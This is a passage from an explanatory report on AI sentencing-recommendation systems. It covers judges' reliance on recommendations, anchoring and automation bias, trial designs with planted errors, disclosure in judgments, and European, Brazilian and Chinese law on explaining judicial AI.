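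Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they disregarded them. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title. Another said the changes only made them "more firmly convinced I was right".

After four interviews, the researchers suspected that their instructions were the problem. They gave the other four judges a live presentation with concrete advice on using the changes, such as discounting the defendant's age if they thought it unimportant. These judges could explain what the changes meant, but like the first four, they misread them in actual cases and then ignored them.

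One judge was a partial exception. The judge said they would have doubts about "the underlying math" if changing a single fact moved the recommendation from B to E. They could also imagine asking about such a fact at a hearing, such as why a defendant had missed court two years earlier. The researchers had hoped for this, but the judge was only describing what they might do.

Yacoby and colleagues attribute the result to legal training. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, for example whether a victim would have been hurt if the driver had braked, but they don't ask what would follow if the defendant had a different past. The judges were thinking about the defendant when they read hypothetical changes that were meant to be about the model.

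That is plausible, but the order of the steps may also have contributed. The judges had announced a decision before they saw the changes, and people don't like to reverse themselves in front of an interviewer. The study was also small, used one design, and had no real defendants.

### Would real past cases fare better?

Past cases avoid the judges' main objection, because they did happen, and judges are used to comparing defendants.

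However, the judges in the PSA study had little interest in how the model worked. They would probably use case A to judge what sentence is right, not to understand how the system arrived at 17 months. Some might also confuse the columns of a comparison table and think the defendant has the four convictions that belong to the man in case A, much as the eight judges mistook hypothetical convictions for real ones.

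Law students seem to use past cases when they sentence. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 94 master's and doctoral students of criminal law in China sentence defendants in four cases, and analysed the answers of 89. The students knew the offence and the relevant law, and saw six past cases but no recommendation. To make the lists of past cases, the researchers sorted 30 retrieved cases for each offence by sentence and divided them into mild, medium and harsh. A light list had three mild and three medium cases, a mixed list had two of each kind, and a harsh list had three medium and three harsh cases. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of these lists for each offence.

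| Offence | Actual sentence | Average with light list | With mixed list | With harsh list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 months | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 42 months | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 39 months | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 156 months | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

For robbery, rape and murder, students with the harsh list imposed significantly longer sentences than students with the mixed list. The light list made no significant difference. But the researchers made 12 comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. Under a strict correction, only the difference between the light and harsh lists for robbery remains significant. The overall direction of the differences is still convincing, but their sizes are uncertain.

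A student who believes that six past cases represent normal practice is right to take the sentences in them seriously. The fault is in how the cases were selected, and nothing on the screen shows it. Collections that contain only published judgments carry the same risk, as described earlier.

Seeing harsher past cases can also lead people to choose lighter sentences. In the injury case, none of the 27 students with the light list chose supervision or detention, the lightest punishments for that offence, but 4 of the 30 with the mixed list and 6 of the 32 with the harsh list did. In interviews, some of these students explained that the past cases were much more serious and had still ended in less than a year in prison, so this defendant deserved less. A test that compares only average sentences would miss such reactions.

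Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most law students lack practical experience of sentencing. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding Relevance Judgments in Legal Case Retrieval* that readers with no legal training would be even poorer stand-ins for judges. They asked 72 people to judge whether past cases were relevant to a new one and to highlight the passages they considered. Some had studied criminal law, some other areas of law, and some no law.

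People without legal training made more mistakes and found the task harder. They paid more attention to the opening sections, about the parties and the history of the proceedings, and less to the detailed facts. They also tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them didn't show that they were right. The two groups with legal training were about equally accurate, but those from outside criminal law disagreed more with one another.

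Participants made more mistakes and felt less sure when a past case was probably irrelevant, which suggests that a display of similar cases should give judges the most help with near misses. When participants considered a case relevant, they concentrated on the summary near the top and looked less at the details. A judge who sees an overlap of 0.82 before opening case A may do the same and miss the threat to a neighbour on page nine.

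### What a displayed sentence does to the judge's own

A number can influence a judge even if she rejects it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, whether or not it is informative. Suppose a judge would have imposed 13 months on her own. She sees the recommendation of 17, thinks it too high and settles on 15. A study that counts agreement would record that she rejected the recommendation, yet it moved her halfway:

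influence of the recommendation = (15 − 13) / (17 − 13) = 0.5

The value is 0 if she keeps her own figure and 1 if she adopts the system's. If 13 months was the better sentence, the defendant serves two extra months because of a recommendation the judge believes she rejected.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional judges. Records from real courts also suggest anchoring. One study cited in the review used errors people made when calculating sentencing guidelines, which closely resemble a wrong number on a screen.

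The past cases can also anchor the judge. On the invented screen, she reads 18 and 22 months before the 8 months in case C. Sorting the same three cases by date instead of overlap might give her a different first impression. A trial could easily test this.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and neglect other relevant information. A judge may accept a recommendation of 17 months even though the file shows that the system recorded the wrong weapon. She may also overlook the defendant's illness because the screen has no field for it. Similar past cases could reduce this bias by giving her something to check, or worsen it by making her think somebody has already done the comparison. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in other fields in which explanations increased trust even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations did not accurately represent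 the system.

To separate the two biases, researchers could show some judges "17 months" as the system's recommendation and others the same figure as the prosecutor's request. Anchoring should affect both groups, so if the system's figure influences judges more, the difference comes from their attitude to the source. That difference may be smaller than expected because judges are used to prosecutors' figures. In a 1975 study in the review, judges setting bail relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation, although they claimed to weigh many factors.

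### When judges follow algorithmic advice

Drawing mostly on evidence from the United States, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. However, their error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive it.

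The 70 per cent figure measures how often judges' decisions agreed with the PSA, which doesn't show how much the PSA influenced them. If the judges would have made the same decision without it in 68 per cent of cases, it changed very little. The review reports no sign so far that judges treat such tools as a shortcut, and in Virginia the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time.

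It is less clear whether judges depart from the advice in the right cases. In Virginia, they tended to be more lenient than the tool depending on a defendant's age, marital status and employment, but they gave Black defendants longer sentences. In another study, which covered 62 judges, those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial. So judges can improve on a recommendation by using facts it leaves out, but they can also use such facts badly.

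These findings may not carry over to a recommended sentence. A judge has to translate a risk score of 4 into a decision, but "17 months" is already a sentence the judge could impose, so it could be a much stronger anchor.

### What judges say about it

Judges' own accounts are useful for design but weak evidence of how much they rely on recommendations. In the PSA study, some judges said they looked mainly at the facts and hardly at the scores, but also described deferring to the recommendation when it was extreme or close to their own view. One believed the court wanted judges to follow the recommendations for the sake of an evaluation, although judges had learned in training that the decision was theirs.

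For *Cui bono?*, Dhungel and Heine (2024) interviewed 20 German judges about AI in the courts up to 2040. The judges expected more digitalisation and a variety of uses for AI. They disagreed about the effect on judicial independence and about whether machine decisions should take precedence if they were better than human ones. Overall, they leaned towards a positive view.

For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held three focus groups in 2025 with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. Participants distinguished a £500 dispute over a used car from a decision to send someone to prison, where people would expect a human judge. First-instance judges wanted to keep finding the facts themselves. One participant doubted that a system working "on a sort of predictive basis" was reasoning at all.

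A Supreme Court judge's description of working with assistants is probably the most relevant to explaining recommendations with similar cases. An assistant may supply an analysis of past cases, but the judge then reads the cases themselves. If judges treated software in the same way, they would open case B and discover the threat to the neighbour. But Supreme Court judges hear few cases and have assistants, whereas a trial judge with a full list may read no further than the overlap figure. Researchers can test this by recording which judgments trial judges open and for how long.

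### What can count as the right answer

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers must know which recommendations are wrong. This is easiest where the law sets a checklist. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments in Los Angeles debt cases. They found major defects that should have prevented judgment in 4 per cent, and errors that required a lower amount in 10 per cent. With attorneys and judges from the court, they designed an assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites its source. In the best results, on requirements that demanded a long search through documents, users with the assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors and saved 34 per cent of the time. The assistant does not recommend sentences or use past cases to explain its output.

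Sentencing has no such checklist, and using the original court's sentence instead can be badly misleading. In the Chinese experiment, the students' average sentence for injury, rape and murder was closer to the actual sentence with the harsh list than with the mixed list. By this measure, a deliberately skewed selection of cases would have appeared to make students more accurate. The original sentence is also only one judge's view, and another judge might have decided differently, as the Texas magistrates often did in similar cases.

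Researchers can test bail decisions against later events, such as whether a released defendant came to court, but they can't know what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released. In sentencing, no later event can show that a 17-month sentence was just.

A panel of judges gives a better standard for checking a recommended sentence. Suppose nine judges read the file separately, without the system, and impose sentences of 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 20 months. Leaving out the lowest and highest gives a range of 10 to 15 months, so a recommendation of 17 months counts as too high. If the panel's sentences run from 6 to 30 months, the judges disagree too much to give a usable answer, and researchers should exclude the case from the count of right and wrong decisions.

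The panel needs the whole case file and a precise question. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) traced legal experts' disagreements about which facts matter to a case's outcome mainly to legal context that the task had left unspecified. Some of the disagreement on a panel may therefore come from a vague question rather than from different views of the case.

The most dependable method is to plant errors. Researchers take a file in which the pistol was dismantled, enter "loaded" in the system's record and let the system compute its recommendation from that. They may not know the ideal sentence, but they know that the recommendation has a false basis and whether the judge noticed. They should plant several kinds of error, because a display of past cases can only help with some of them:

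- a wrong entry in the record of the case at hand, which the judge can spot by comparing the table with the file
- a past sentence that an appeal court has set aside, which she can spot only if she checks what happened to the case afterwards
- an important fact with no field, such as an illness, which she has to remember from the file
- a skewed selection of cases, which she can hardly detect unless the screen shows what is missing.

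### A trial that a court could run

The participants should be judges who sentence in the relevant field. The system should compute its recommendation from the cases it shows, because otherwise the trial would measure only how persuasive the display is. Each judge decides 12 invented but realistic files, and the files rotate so that each appears equally often in every condition.

| Files per judge | Recommendation | Past cases | Planted errors |
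|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | no | – |
| 2 | no | yes | – |
| 4 | yes | no | in 2 |
| 4 | yes | yes | in 2 |

The files without a recommendation show how the judges decide on their own and whether past cases alone change the sentences they give. Comparing the two larger groups shows whether adding past cases to a recommendation helps judges tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which is the main question.

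Half of the judges enter a provisional sentence before the screen shows anything else, so that researchers can calculate the influence of the recommendation as in the example of 13, 15 and 17 months. The other half see everything at once, because writing down a figure may make a judge less willing to change it. The software records the time, the judgments opened and the final sentence, and judges give a short reason whenever they depart from the recommendation. After the last file, the judges predict what the system would recommend if one fact were different. Given the experience with the PSA, the question should make clear that it is about the software and that nothing about the defendant has changed. Ratings of liking and trust come last.

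The main obstacle is finding enough judges. To detect reliably that showing judges past cases raises the share of wrong recommendations they follow from 30 to 45 per cent, researchers need about 160 decisions on wrong recommendations in each of the two larger groups. With two per judge, 80 judges would be the minimum, and 100 would be safer because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar. The Chinese students took about 75 minutes for four cases and a questionnaire, so 12 files would take nearly four hours.

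Half of the recommendations in the trial are wrong, which is also far more than a court would tolerate. Judges who notice may become suspicious, so the trial could underestimate how often they would follow a wrong recommendation in daily work. Planting fewer errors would reduce this problem but require more judges. A smaller follow-up after judges have used the system for some months could show whether habit or a heavy workload changes the result.

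Researchers are not allowed to plant errors in real defendants' cases, but they could decide at random whether the judge sees the past cases with the recommendation, much as the PSA trial varied who received the score. They could then compare sentences, departures from the recommendation and successful appeals, though appeals reveal only some errors.

Before the first session, the court should write down what would count as success. A sensible rule is that adding cases must reduce the share of wrong recommendations that judges follow, without reducing the share of right ones they follow by more than, say, five percentage points. The display in the invented trial fails this rule because judges followed 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations with it and 30 per cent without it.

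## Using the cases in a judgment and letting the parties challenge them

A judge who uses a well-tested display of similar cases still has to write a judgment. The defendant, the prosecutor and an appeal court will check that judgment without having seen the display.

### From the screen to the reasons

In the weapons case, the system recommends 17 months and shows cases A, B and C. The judge should first compare the system's record of the current case with the file, because a wrong entry distorts its overlap with every past case. Then she should read the three judgments, since the threat to a neighbour in case B appears only in the text. The judgments don't show whether an appeal court later changed the sentence, so she has to look that up separately.

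Next, she should consider how each difference should affect the sentence. The man in case A had four previous convictions instead of two and got 18 months. The man in case C had a dismantled gas pistol and got 8 months. If both sentences were right and nothing else distinguishes the cases, the defendant should get more than 8 months and less than 18. The comparison gives her this range but doesn't show that the sentence should be 17 months.

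The judge also needs to look for counter-cases outside the system, because it searches only its own collection. She can search another database by words instead of fields, and ask both sides at the hearing to name decisions that support them. The defence has a strong motive to find the case that ended in 12 months.

Finally, her reasons must justify the sentence without relying on the system. A simple check is to cross out every mention of the software, the recommendation and the overlap figures, and see whether the rest still supports the sentence. *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Bex and Prakken) compares a prediction system to a law journal. A court may decide that a journal is good enough for its library, but a judge who reads an article in it still has to assess the article's content.

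### An unsound and a sound passage

Both of these passages are invented. The first is unsound:

> The decision-support system recommends 17 months. It relies on three comparable cases, the closest of which overlaps by 82 per cent. The court sees no special circumstances that would justify a departure. The sentence is therefore 17 months.

The defendant can't tell from this passage which facts counted against him. It treats the overlap as if it measured legal weight. Worse, the phrase "special circumstances" makes 17 months the default, so he would have to prove he is an exception.

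Bex and Prakken explain why a prediction is not the normal outcome of a case. Suppose 80 per cent of people with an Italian first name are Italian. Someone who knows only that a man is called Giovanni can reasonably put the chance that he is Italian at 80 per cent, but not after learning that he has a Dutch surname. A judge who has read the file is like the person who has learned the surname, because she always knows more about the case than the system's output.

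The second passage is sound:

> The defendant carried a loaded pistol in public and has two previous convictions. In case A, the court imposed 18 months for the same conduct on a man with four previous convictions, so the sentence here must be lower. Case B (22 months) is of little help, because the man there had a bullet in the barrel and had threatened a neighbour. Case C (8 months) concerned a dismantled gas pistol and was much less serious. The defence cites case E, in which a man with a loaded pistol received 12 months, but he, unlike the defendant, had handed in the weapon himself. The court considers 15 months appropriate. The court used a decision-support system, which recommended 17 months and displayed cases A, B and C. Both sides received the recommendation and the three judgments before the hearing. The court does not follow the recommendation because case B raised it considerably.

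This passage would still justify 15 months without its second paragraph, which discloses the AI's recommendation of 17. The disclosure is useful because the recommendation may have anchored the judge's figure, even if her reasons for 15 months are good and honest. The defence can only raise this on appeal if it knows about the recommendation.

### What to record and disclose

| What the court records | What people can check with it later |
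|---|---|
| Software version and date of the case collection | Whether the recommendation can be reproduced |
| The system's record of the case at hand, with corrections | Whether the system used the right facts |
| The recommendation | How far the sentence departs from it |
| The cases shown, with their order, overlaps and outcomes | Whether the judge saw a counter-case |
| The next ten cases in the ranking | Whether the selection was one-sided |
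| The judge's provisional sentence, if she entered one | How far the recommendation moved her |
| Whether she followed the recommendation, and why | Whether judges depart from it in the right cases |

The version matters because small changes to a model can have large effects, as the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte) point out. They recommend a logging function for every AI tool in the courts, even where the law doesn't require one. Courts would also have to settle where to store the logs, who may see them and for how long. The court presidents want the judiciary to own all the documentation and to specify in its contracts what vendors of closed systems must supply.

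The parties don't need the whole log. They could reasonably get everything the system displayed and the next ten cases, while only the people who evaluate the system see the judge's provisional sentence. In many countries a judge's deliberations are secret, and a judge who expects the defence to read her provisional sentence may stop entering an honest one.

The parties should get this material before the judgment, while they can still influence it. In a 2026 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Ljubiša Metikoš listed questions that litigants might ask about a judge's AI tools, including why the system compares their case with these cases and not others. To answer that, the court has to disclose the selection rule and the cases that were narrowly left out.

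Past cases are easier for the parties to challenge than other explanations. Metikoš and van Domselaar report the objection that most litigants and their lawyers lack the skills to audit an AI system, but any defence lawyer can read case B and find the threat to the neighbour. She needs access to the case, though, and a collection built from a court's internal files contains judgments that nobody outside the court can read. The court would then have to hand over an anonymised copy of every case it displays. It should also let the defence run the system with a disputed fact changed. If the defence says the pistol was unloaded, both sides can see what the system recommends for an unloaded pistol.

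### The law in Europe

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that this includes a reasoned judgment and adversarial proceedings, which means the court must disclose the relevant documents it holds. When they wrote in December 2025, no case law had clarified how these requirements apply to a judge's AI tools.

The duty to give reasons is modest at the European level. A court must answer only the arguments that could decide the case. If the defence objects that case B raised the recommendation by almost three months and has little in common with the defendant's case, a judge who adopts the recommended 17 months would probably have to respond.

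It is harder to say whether adversarial proceedings require the court to disclose the three cases. Judges routinely read past decisions without telling the parties, because a court is supposed to know the law. But a list of past sentences is also evidence of what other courts do, and the recommendation resembles an expert's opinion on the defendant. That is a good argument for disclosure, but no court has settled the question.

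The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific. It classes as high-risk those systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts. Purely administrative tools, such as software for anonymising judgments, are exempt. The invented screen is high-risk because it proposes a sentence for a particular defendant. A search tool that shows past sentences without recommending one is less certain to qualify, because the Act does not make clear whether a system must help with both research and applying the law. Providers can also take their system out of the class by deciding for themselves that it poses no significant risk.

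For high-risk systems, the provider must build in logging and supply instructions for use, and the court must assess the effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Older guidance for courts therefore often gives the wrong date.

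Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision relies on the output of a high-risk system and adversely affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

The second paragraph of the sound passage might well satisfy Article 86. It is unclear whether the defendant could also demand the field weights behind the 0.82. The German white paper discussed in the first section calls for giving affected people access to every factor and its weight, which is more than Article 86 clearly requires.

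The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also contains a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice called it a genuine right whose main purpose is to let people contest a decision. But it covers only solely automated decisions, so Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that it would apply to "robot judges" and not to human judges who use software. A defendant could argue that a judge who always adopts the recommendation is effectively a robot judge, but he would need evidence, such as a log showing that she never opened the past cases. In a weapons case he would face another obstacle, because a separate EU directive governs data processing in criminal justice.

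### Brazil and China

*Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* (Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2026) finds similar gaps in the EU, Brazil and China. In all three, due process standards support a right to an explanation but don't define it. Data protection law and AI regulation are more explicit, but often exclude the uses of AI that affect litigants most.

Brazil has unusually strict rules on how judges use past cases. Under its 2015 Code of Civil Procedure, a judgment counts as unreasoned if it merely cites a precedent without identifying the grounds that decided it and showing that the new case fits them. The same applies if a party relies on a precedent and the judge refuses to follow it without showing that the new case is relevantly different or that the precedent is out of date. A 2019 reform added the same rules to criminal procedure. The unsound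 passage would be at serious risk in Brazil even if no software were involved, because it compares none of its three cases with the defendant's.

In July 2020, China's Supreme People's Court issued guiding opinions that require judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when there is no clear rule for the case. Cases count as similar if they are alike in their basic facts, the points in dispute and the applicable law. Judges must search the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases" first, then its other decisions, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next higher court and their own court. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must respond to it in the judgment. Other similar cases serve only as a reference.

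The Chinese order puts legal authority first, while the invented screen sorts only by overlap. A designer could combine the two by grouping the cases by court and sorting them by overlap within each group. The 2020 rules govern a judge's search, but don't give a defendant a way to find out how software produced a recommendation. In the interview, Metikoš called China a frontrunner in using AI in courts but not in regulating it, and considered Brazil the better example because it has detailed rules on AI in the courtroom.

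### What kind of explanation should the defendant get?

None of these laws settles what an explanation must contain, so Metikoš and van Domselaar turn to philosophy. They ask whether an explanation should be general or specific to the case, whether it must be faithful to the model or only plausible, and whether courts should use a simpler, interpretable model even if it is less accurate. The answers depend on what one thinks a fair procedure is for.

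| Purpose of the procedure | General or specific? | Faithful or plausible? | Simpler model, even if less accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the combined cost of errors and proceedings low (utilitarian) | specific, if worth the cost | faithful | only if the benefits exceed the costs |
| Giving each person the correct decision (Ronald Dworkin) | specific | faithful | not if wrong decisions become much more likely |
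| Respecting people as rational agents (dignity) | specific | plausible is enough | not needed, by implication |
| Treating people as equals and listening to them (relational) | specific, with general information as a supplement | plausible is enough | not needed |
| Metikoš and van Domselaar's own view | specific | faithful | can be justified |

All five rows support specific explanations, because a general account of how the software works doesn't help a defendant argue about his own case. But a utilitarian might give him no explanation if the case is minor and the software saves enough money.

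The main disagreement is about whether an explanation must be faithful to the software's actual reasoning. The dignity view compares software with human judges, whose real motives may include their upbringing or a bad mood. Litigants never see these motives and argue about the stated reasons instead, so on this view, demanding more of software would be a double standard. Metikoš and van Domselaar object that plausible explanations can be "procedural sedatives" that make a procedure feel fair while the injustice continues.

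For example, suppose a network adds three months for defendants from one town, and a defendant from that town receives cases A, B and C as a plausible explanation. His lawyer attacks case B at length, and the judge listens carefully. The defendant has taken part in the hearing and may well feel respected, but he never learns that the network added three months because of his town.

Even if the judge's reasons are sufficient on their own, the three added months may have led her to choose a longer sentence, so it seems right to require faithfulness from a system that recommends a sentence.

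Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that simpler models may regain some of their lost accuracy if defendants can contest the system and correct its errors. They also note that simpler models are sometimes just as accurate. A further reason to prefer simpler models in sentencing is that accuracy there means agreement with past sentences, which may themselves have been wrong. Losing some accuracy therefore matters less than it would in a field with known right answers.

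The right to an explanation also puts a burden on the defendant, because contesting an AI system takes time, money and knowledge. Metikoš would therefore rather see AI used against a large company suspected of fraud than in a social welfare case. By that standard, weapons cases with defendants who can't afford an expert would be a bad place to start.

### Should judges have to explain their use of AI?

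Courts could require every judgment to include an account of the software. Under the strictest version of this rule, the judge would name the system and its known weaknesses, and explain why and at what stage she used it, how she checked its output, and whether it changed her mind. She would also explain how the system works and, where necessary, why it produced that output.

This would force her to think about the recommendation before adopting it, and it would give an appeal court something to review. But it has several drawbacks:

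- Judges lack the technical training to explain a neural network, and a short course won't change that.
- The extra writing could take up the time that the software was supposed to save.
- Pages of technical detail may bury the reasons that matter to the defendant.
- The judge would have to defend a product that somebody else designed, while its vendor stays out of the courtroom.
- Losing parties could appeal over the quality of the explanation alone. Brazil's stricter duty to give reasons has already led to many appeals of this kind.

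It is also hard for a judge to say accurately whether the system changed her mind. People affected by anchoring usually don't notice it, so she may sincerely write that the recommendation made no difference. A provisional sentence that she entered before seeing the recommendation is better evidence.

Most of these problems shrink if the court administration and the judge divide the work. The administration can publish a technical description of each version of the system, including its error rates and selection rule, and have the description checked independently. The German court presidents suggest regular certification, either by outsiders or by the judiciary's own bodies, and warn against internal guidelines that put too much responsibility on individual users. The judge would then add only what she alone knows, as in the second paragraph of the sound passage.

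### Do similar cases make sentencing more consistent?

Supporters of prediction systems often promise more consistent decisions. Bex and Prakken point out that consistency can mean several things, and that the promise is doubtful in each sense.

Consistency can mean that different judges would decide the same case in the same way. Courts could guarantee this by requiring all judges to adopt the system's figure, but then every judge would also repeat any errors in the past decisions. If judges treat the figure as only one consideration, they can't learn from it what their colleagues would decide after reading the whole file.

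The panel of nine judges from the previous section had a reasonable range of 10 to 15 months. Suppose each judge sees the recommendation of 17 months and moves halfway towards it.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest sentence | 9 and 20 months | 13 and 18.5 months |
| Average sentence | 12.9 months | 14.9 months |
| Sentences between 10 and 15 months | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

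The average defendant now serves two months more, and fewer sentences are within the reasonable range. A court that measured only consistency would still call the system a success, because the judges differ by half as much as before.

Consistency can also mean that similar cases end in similar ways. But a model trained on text can miss a small difference in wording that matters greatly in law, or react to one that has no legal importance. Showing past cases at least lets the judge reject a bad match, but Bex and Prakken insist that showing similar cases alone is not a genuine legal explanation. The system would also have to connect the cases to legal reasons, for example by showing which differences make one case more serious than another.

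Finally, someone might care only about the number of wrong decisions over many cases. A bank, for example, accepts that it will misjudge some loan customers as long as it loses less money overall, while each customer wants the bank to consider her own situation. If research showed that judges made fewer mistakes by always following a system, Bex and Prakken would see no objection in principle to a court doing so to minimise errors. But they believe that most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, and that always following the system would probably violate current rules. If judges followed it only sometimes, the long-run benefit might disappear.

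Bex and Prakken also see no reason to assume that judges without software are less consistent. That may be too cautious for some courts. In the Texas bail study, magistrates often disagreed on similar cases, so there was room for improvement. Experiments are needed to test whether showing magistrates past cases would make them agree more often and decide correctly more often. Bex and Prakken want such experiments to involve actual legal decision-makers.

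### When recommendations become past cases

When judges follow a system's recommendations, their decisions enter the collection of past cases and affect the next recommendation. Suppose four defendants with identical records appear in court one after another, the system bases each recommendation on the average of the three closest cases, and the judge always follows the recommendation.

| Defendant | Three closest cases (sentence in months) | Recommendation |
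|---|---|---|
| First | A (18), B (22), C (8) | 17 months |
| Second | first defendant (17), A (18), B (22) | 19 months |
| Third | first defendant (17), second defendant (19), A (18) | 18 months |
| Fourth | first defendant (17), second defendant (19), third defendant (18) | 18 months |

The second defendant gets two months more than the first because the first man's case has pushed the lenient case C off the list, not because a judge decided that the offence deserved more. By the fourth defendant, the screen shows three cases with an overlap of 1.00 and sentences of 17 to 19 months. All three sentences came from the system, though together they look like settled practice.

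Testing the system's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. As Bex and Prakken note, if all judges blindly follow a system, its predictions become 100 per cent accurate, and people start to treat the predicted decision as legally correct even when nobody can justify it.

A defender of the system could reply that human precedent works the same way. One court chooses 18 months, others follow, and after ten years 18 months is the usual sentence, even though the first judge may have had no better reason to choose 18 than 14. Courts value this consistency because defendants can then expect similar treatment.

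The reply is partly right, since feedback alone is no reason to reject the system. However, a judge who follows an earlier court usually cites it, so a later reader can see that ten decisions rest on one and can criticise that court's reasons. On the screen, the three decisions that followed recommendations look independent. A precedent also spreads gradually and meets resistance from some courts, whereas a shared system can give every court in the country the same figure at once.

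The court can restore some of this information by recording with each new case in the collection the recommendation that the judge saw and whether she followed it. The screen could then show "recommendation followed" next to the sentence. The system could also leave such cases out of its calculation, but its data on sentencing practice would then slowly go out of date. A better option is to ask judges for a provisional sentence before they see the recommendation, at least in a random share of cases, and to calculate future recommendations from those provisional sentences. If a judge enters 13 months, sees a recommendation of 17 and imposes 15, the collection would store all three numbers, and the next recommendation would use the 13.
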